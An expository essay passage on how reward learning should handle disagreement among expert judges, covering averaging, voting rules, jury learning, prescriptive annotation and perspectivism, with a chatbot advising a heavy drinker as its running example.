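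A surgeon shouldn't judge a stitch by a single result, because a sound stitch can leak if the patient's tissue is weak. The anaesthetists who judged identical care more harshly after a permanent injury gave the outcome too much weight. Records of many similar stitches are better evidence, but even with them a surgeon still has to decide whether a neater scar is worth a longer operation.

The therapist's reply divides in a similar way. In Jafari and colleagues' study, Psychiatrist B was mainly concerned with whether a person would go on to seek help, which involves a prediction that records could show to be wrong. Psychiatrist C insisted on reminding users that they were talking to an AI, and this is harder to classify. Suppose a trial found that the reminder made no difference to what users did next. If C then stopped asking for it, C had been predicting its effects, but if C still insisted,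 C thought users were owed the reminder, and the trial couldn't refute that.

The poem has no equivalent of the falling box. Hume appeals to time, since Homer pleased readers in Athens and still pleased them in Paris two thousand years later. That is good evidence that the admiration wasn't a passing fashion, but the evidence is itself made up of verdicts. Showing that an expert needs to be well informed doesn't separate detection from idealised judgement either, because information matters on both readings. The two differ over whether an expert who has seen everything relevant, in good conditions, could still be wrong. We can easily imagine such an expert misjudging a grasp, but it is hard to imagine the same for a poem.

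These questions are also more about the task than about the expert's temperament. If the box falls and a stubborn judge won't change her score, her refusal doesn't make the grasp good.

### What the learner should correct

The choice of reading changes what counts as bias. Bias was the gap between E[s], the judge's average score for a piece of behaviour, and v, the correct score. If E\*[s] is the average she would give when informed, practised and unprejudiced, then

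- if she detects: v is independent of her scores, so bias = E[s] − v
- if she defines: v = E[s], so bias = 0
- if an idealised version of her defines: v = E\*[s], so bias = E[s] − E\*[s]

If the expert defines good behaviour, her only errors are slips, such as pressing the wrong key, mixing up two clips or marking carelessly late in the day. Asking her again will catch most of these. If she detects good behaviour, she can also misjudge it, so designers should check her judgements against outcomes and test questions, and overrule her where the evidence is good enough.

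Suppose the judge who gives a smooth but loose grasp a 3, when it is worth 1, lowers her score to 1.5 after the designers show her several such grasps dropping their boxes. If she was detecting a value of 1, her new score is still half a point too high. If her informed verdict sets the standard, the correct score is 1.5, and her original score had a bias of 1.5 points. If whatever verdict she gives at the time sets the standard, she has changed her mind, and both scores were right when she gave them.

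The experiment separates her mistaken belief about loose grasps from her preference for smooth ones. But the designers chose the clips, and a biased selection could have shifted her judgement in either direction. Deciding which information improves a judgement requires one of the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann showed a learner can't do without.

A single score can mix facts with tastes, so Coyne recommends splitting it into parts and collecting each part differently. People with the relevant knowledge should judge whether a medicine's dose is correct. The developer can choose whether a chatbot sounds excited or neutral, but should consult the community concerned about whether an expression is offensive. Agreement between labellers is a sensible check on the dose, although they may share a mistake, but it is the wrong check where people are entitled to differ.

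Developers also need to be honest about whether they treat the expert as detecting good behaviour or defining it. A company might announce that independent experts set its standards, yet drop any expert who disagrees with its staff. Coyne calls this misattribution and warns that it can appear to shift responsibility for harm onto the experts even though the company keeps most of the control.

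## Which reward should be learned when experts disagree?

Suppose a man tells a chatbot he has started drinking every night, and two psychiatrists, Anna and Ben, each give three possible replies a score out of ten. Anna thinks the chatbot should briefly say it can't treat him, then refer him to a doctor. Ben thinks it should keep him talking, because many people in his position never see a doctor.

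| Reply | Anna | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refers him to a doctor | 9 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Keeps him talking | 2 | 9 | 5.5 |
| Sympathises briefly, then refers him | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The mixed reply has the highest average, although neither psychiatrist would choose it. It may be a fair compromise, but if both consider any reply rated below 7 unfit to send, averaging selects the one reply they would both reject. Jafari and colleagues object to averaging their three psychiatrists' ratings because the psychiatrists had different clinical outlooks, and the midpoint may not reflect the view of any of them.

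### Averaging and majority vote

A learner that pools the scores will average them even if nobody asks it to. Suppose that both judges score every reply, and least squares fits one prediction f to their scores s₁ and s₂. If s̄ is the average of the two scores, then

(s₁ − f)² + (s₂ − f)² = 2(s̄ − f)² + (s₁ − s₂)²/2

The last term measures the disagreement but doesn't contain f, so the learner ends up with the same reward function it would have learned from the averages alone.

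That is the right result when the judges are estimating the same quality and their errors are independent. If Anna and Ben were both judging how firmly a robot holds a box, each with a typical error of one point, their average would have a typical error of about 0.7. It wouldn't matter that the average matched neither judge's score. But if the scores in the table were estimates of this kind, they would imply typical errors of about four points, and a lead of half a point would be almost no evidence of a real difference.

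Averages also depend on how widely each judge spreads their scores. If Ben held the same opinions but gave scores of 5, 6.75 and 6, the averages would be 7, 4.4 and 6, and Anna's favourite would win. Designers can rescale every judge's scores to the same spread, but that exaggerates differences that a judge really considers small.

A majority vote avoids the problem of scale by counting only which label or reply each judge picks. The resulting set of labels may still closely match those of only a few voters. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, 2023) describes 13 radiologists who diagnosed 427 images. No radiologist agreed with the majority on more than 89% of the images. This is a weak argument against voting on diagnoses, because the figures would be the same if the majority were correcting each radiologist's separate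 mistakes. It is a better argument against voting on questions where raters can legitimately disagree.

Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) describe a stricter version of majority voting, which they call a qualified majority. It collects at least 12 labels per case, keeps the majority label only if the majority is statistically significant, and otherwise discards the case. The remaining labels are more dependable, but the learner gets no guidance on the contested cases.

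### Trusting some judges more than others

If judges estimate the same quality with different amounts of noise, the best weights for averaging their estimates are proportional to 1/variance. For two unbiased judges with independent errors and variances of 1 and 4, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the weighted average has a variance of 0.8. An equal average has a variance of 1.25, which is worse than using the better judge alone.

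The designers rarely know these variances. They usually estimate each judge's reliability from agreement with the others, which makes a judge with an unusual standard look unreliable.

The danger is greatest with a method like that of Hosseini and colleagues, which reverses the answers of any expert it assigns negative trust. In one simulated robot-arm task, three experts judged correctly and one consistently preferred the worse behaviour. The agent trained with their method succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for an agent trained on the true reward. When all four experts were trusted equally, the success rate stayed close to zero.

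The reversed expert could instead be Ben, and the three reliable ones could be psychiatrists who share Anna's view. If most of the comparisons are between a referral and a longer conversation, Ben's choices will be nearly the opposite of theirs. The learner would then assign him negative trust and treat his praise of a warm reply as evidence against warmth. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say that inverting a dissenter's choices is appropriate only when everyone shares an underlying objective. Their method also has only one trust value per expert, so it can't assign Ben high trust on tone and low trust on medication.

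### Learning what each judge would say

Designers can instead fit a separate reward function for each judge. This preserves the judges' different standards but needs more data. Under El Asri and colleagues' guarantee, the expected squared error is inversely proportional to the number of scores, so if k judges share the scoring equally, the error for each reward function is k times what it would be with all the scores.

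*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) reduces this burden by training one neural network on everyone's ratings. The network combines a description of the item with a description of the judge to predict how that person would rate it, even if nobody has rated it before, much as a film recommender predicts what a particular viewer will like. Whoever runs the system specifies the make-up of a jury, for example six women and six men. The system draws 100 matching juries, averages the predicted scores within each, and returns the median of those averages.

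They trained it on 107,620 social media comments, each rated by five people from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). The table gives the average error in predicting one person's rating of a new comment.

| What the model knows about the rater | Average error |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 |
| Groups, such as gender and politics | 0.81 |
| Groups and individual identity | 0.61 |

The standard model, which used no information about the rater, had its highest error, 1.12, for Black raters. Jury learning reduced this to 0.65.

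Gordon and colleagues then asked moderators of online communities to design juries. The 16 juries they could analyse had 2.9 times as many non-white members as the pool that produced the original labels, and changed an average of 13.6% of the verdicts on whether a comment was toxic. The changes were concentrated on comments that people disagreed about. The choice of jury therefore affects the verdicts, but the experiment had no independent standard for toxicity, so it doesn't show that the new verdicts were better.

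Demographic groups also seem to be a crude way to select a standard, because most of the improvement in the table came from knowing the individual. A developer who wanted a jury of psychiatrists would probably learn more from their clinical outlooks than from their age or gender. Whichever jurors are picked, the system still averages their scores, so a jury of Anna and Ben would again choose the mixed reply.

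With separate predictions, the developer can match the standard to the user. Gordon and colleagues imagine a doctor consulting a jury that reflects a particular patient's priorities about quality of life. In the drinking example, the chatbot could offer a referral or keep talking, depending on which the man wants. Anna might object that some people prefer to keep talking because it lets them put off seeing a doctor. Letting the user's preference decide is therefore also a choice of standard, and she might reject it.

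### Choosing one standard in advance

A developer who needs consistent behaviour can write down a standard before collecting any judgements. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues call this prescriptive annotation. Annotators apply the written standard even if they disagree with it. In descriptive annotation, they give their own opinions, as in a survey. A researcher studying attitudes to hate speech needs a descriptive dataset, whereas a company enforcing its content policy needs a prescriptive one.

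Röttger and colleagues asked three groups of 20 people to label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Agreement beyond chance (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Give your own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply these detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply this short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

People asked to apply a standard but given only a short definition of it agreed with each other no more than people giving their own opinions. Detailed guidelines may work less well on professionals with firm views. The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study had a rubric and a calibration session but still disagreed, and the researchers attribute this to the psychiatrists' different outlooks, not to misunderstood instructions. Stricter instructions might have made their scores more consistent, but it is less clear that they would persuade a psychiatrist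 to pass a reply she considered dangerous.

High agreement also doesn't show whether the guidelines are good. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, found that stricter guidelines eliminated disagreement without improving quality, because they forced people to give answers they might not believe. They cite a guideline under which a sentence about Monica Lewinsky coming somewhere to escape the chaos in the capital counts as stating that she is in the capital. Everyone who follows this guideline will give the same answer, which is wrong on one clear reading of the sentence.

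Outsiders can read a written standard and object to it. If the developer adopts Anna's view, Ben can point to the sentence he thinks will drive people away. He couldn't do that with a reward function fitted to a pool of unexplained scores. But somebody still has to decide what the guidelines say, and Röttger and colleagues warn that this can exclude minority views if the people who hold them don't take part.

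### Voting rules

Social choice theory studies how a group should combine its members' preferences, as in an election. Most AI developers already combine human feedback with a voting rule, though they don't call it one. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) argues that developers should use social choice theory to decide who gives feedback, what kind to collect and how to combine it.

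Suppose that five judges rank three replies. Three of them prefer the referral, then the conversation, then a lecture on the dangers of alcohol. The other two prefer the conversation, then the lecture, then the referral. Each judge compares every pair, which gives 15 comparisons:

- The conversation wins 7.
- The referral wins 6.
- The lecture wins 2.

When judges compare every pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry model gives the highest reward to the reply with the most wins. This amounts to the Borda count, a voting rule that awards points by rank. The conversation therefore gets the highest reward, although three of the five judges prefer the referral to it. Without the lecture, the agent would learn to give the referral instead, even though no judge ranks the lecture first.

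*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys research that looks for failures of this sort by checking training methods against the properties a fair voting rule should have. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models, Lambert cites Kenneth Arrow's 1950 proof that, with three or more options, no rule for combining individual rankings into a collective one can meet a few basic fairness conditions at once. The lecture example violates one of these conditions, that the collective order of two replies should depend only on how people rank those two.

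Deciding each pair by majority satisfies that condition but can produce a cycle. If three judges rank the replies A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No reward function can reproduce all three majorities, because A would have to score higher than itself.

Arrow's theorem concerns rankings. Scores can avoid it because they also show how strongly each judge feels, but they are easy to manipulate. If Anna dishonestly cuts her scores for the other two replies to 1, the averages become 5.5 for the referral, 5 for the conversation and 3.5 for the mixed reply, so the referral, her favourite, wins.

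Voting rules are most useful when the voters have some right to decide. Three psychiatrists hired for a study don't represent their profession or its patients, and counting their votes fairly wouldn't change that. A vote also doesn't help with a factual question if most of the voters are wrong.

### Keeping the disagreement

Some researchers think that developers are too quick to combine judgements. Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026), who reviewed research on data labelling from 2020 to 2025, call treating disagreement as technical noise the "consensus trap". Aroyo and Welty argued in 2015 that disagreement carries information. In their work on medical texts, people judged whether sentences said that antibiotics treat typhus. Everyone agreed that one sentence did, because it called antibiotics the first-line treatment for signs of typhus. They disagreed about another, which said that, with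 antibiotics in short supply, DDT was used in wartime against the insects that spread typhus. That sentence implies that antibiotics treat typhus but doesn't clearly state it. The disagreement showed that the sentence was unclear, which a majority vote would have hidden.

Cabitza and colleagues call the general position perspectivism and distinguish a weak form from a strong one. Weak perspectivism collects many judgements and then combines them into one label. Strong perspectivism keeps all the judgements throughout training and testing, for example by training the model to predict that 60% of judges will approve. This preserves minority views in the data and shows where a confident answer would be misleading. It also costs more and makes testing harder, because the model has no single correct answer to match.

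Aroyo and Welty go further and claim that "outside mathematics, truth is entirely relative". Their evidence doesn't support this. People can reasonably disagree about what a sentence implies, but whether antibiotics treat typhus doesn't depend on how they read the sentence. The paper also reports that the crowd was 81% accurate and medical experts 79%, and calculating those figures requires treating some answers as correct.

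The main objection to perspectivism is that it can protect plain mistakes. If a radiologist overlooks a fracture, a dataset that keeps every judgement will record "no fracture" as one view of the image. Perspectivists know about this problem. Aroyo and Welty label a worker low quality if she consistently disagrees with the crowd and doesn't generally agree with any other worker. They report that their measures are more than 90% effective at identifying low-quality workers.

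That filter removes careless people but keeps mistakes that several people share. Aroyo and Welty themselves report that medical experts often marked a sentence as stating a relation that it didn't state, because they knew the relation to be true. For instance, they marked haemophilia as the cause of a joint disease in a sentence that mentioned only a "relationship" between the two. Experts who make the same mistake agree with one another, so the filter would keep their answers. It could also remove the only person who was right. Cabitza and colleagues list separating subjectivity from error as an open problem, and ask when it is possible at all.

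### Telling a mistake from a different standard

Low agreement among experts doesn't necessarily mean they want different things. Basile and colleagues place judgements on a spectrum from subjective to objective and relate a task's place on it to how much raters agree. They also cite a kappa of only 0.25 for grading ovarian cancer slides. Pathologists may disagree that much because the slides are hard to read, even if they all want the same thing from a grade.

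Asking each judge to score the same behaviour twice separates lasting differences from noise. Suppose two judges are equally noisy, with variance σ², and differ by a stable amount d. The average squared gap between one judge's two scores is 2σ², and the average squared gap between the judges is d² + 2σ². If these averages are 4 and 10, d² is 6 and the stable difference is about 2.4 points.

A consistent difference between experts could still come from a mistake, because an expert can apply a false belief as consistently as a principle. The designers have to find out what the difference depends on.

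| Check | Careless slip | Mistaken belief | Different standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score it again without seeing the first score | Score usually changes | Score stays | Score stays |
| Discuss it with a judge who disagrees | She corrects it | She may change her mind if shown evidence | They agree on the facts but not the score |
| Ask for her reasons | She has none, or they don't fit the recording | She makes a claim that someone could test | She says what she thinks matters more |
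| Compare many cases | No pattern | Gap appears where the belief matters | Gap appears where the standards conflict |

None of these checks is enough alone. Cabitza and colleagues cite a study in which raters identifying Parkinson's disease disagreed on more than half of the cases, and structured group discussion didn't fully resolve the disagreement. Whether a patient has Parkinson's is a question of fact, so disagreement can survive discussion without reflecting different standards. Agreement after discussion is ambiguous too, because the more junior judge may have given way. People can also invent respectable reasons for a score after giving it.

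In Jafari and colleagues' study, Psychiatrist A gave a higher score than Psychiatrist C in 52% of comparisons and a lower one in 15%. Noise alone wouldn't produce such a lopsided split. The interviews suggest that some of the gap came from different standards, particularly C's insistence that the chatbot identify itself as an AI. But Jafari and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians' judgements of suicide risk were only marginally better than chance. When two psychiatrists disagree about whether a reply will lead someone to self-harm, at least one of them may well be making a bad prediction, and treating the disagreement as a difference in clinical philosophy would leave that error uncorrected.

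The drinking example could involve both. Ben's low score for the referral is based partly on the belief that people referred by a chatbot don't go to the doctor, which records could test. It may also be based on the view that turning away a distressed person is wrong, which records couldn't test.

### The agent still has to act

Even if a dataset preserves both Anna's and Ben's standards, the chatbot can send only one reply to the man who is drinking. If it sends the reply with the highest average score, it sends the mixed reply. It also sends the mixed reply if it picks the one whose lowest score is highest, a rule meant to protect whoever would be most unhappy. If it counts how many judges give each reply at least 7, the referral and the conversation tie. Picking between those two at random gives each psychiatrist's view an equal chance, but it leaves the man's treatment to luck.

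Keeping the disagreement in the data therefore postpones the choice of whose standard to use. This can be useful because the developer can see what depends on the choice before making it. In Gordon and colleagues' test, about 86% of the verdicts stayed the same under the moderators' juries. For the others, their system can search for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict. If replacing one juror in twelve is enough, the verdict depends heavily on who sits on the jury, and the developer could send the case to a person.

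Whoever chooses the jury will need a standard for choosing it too. Gordon and colleagues warn that a company might use a jury to avoid taking a position and then blame the jury for the result. They argue that the company should publish who is on the jury and remain accountable for what its system does.
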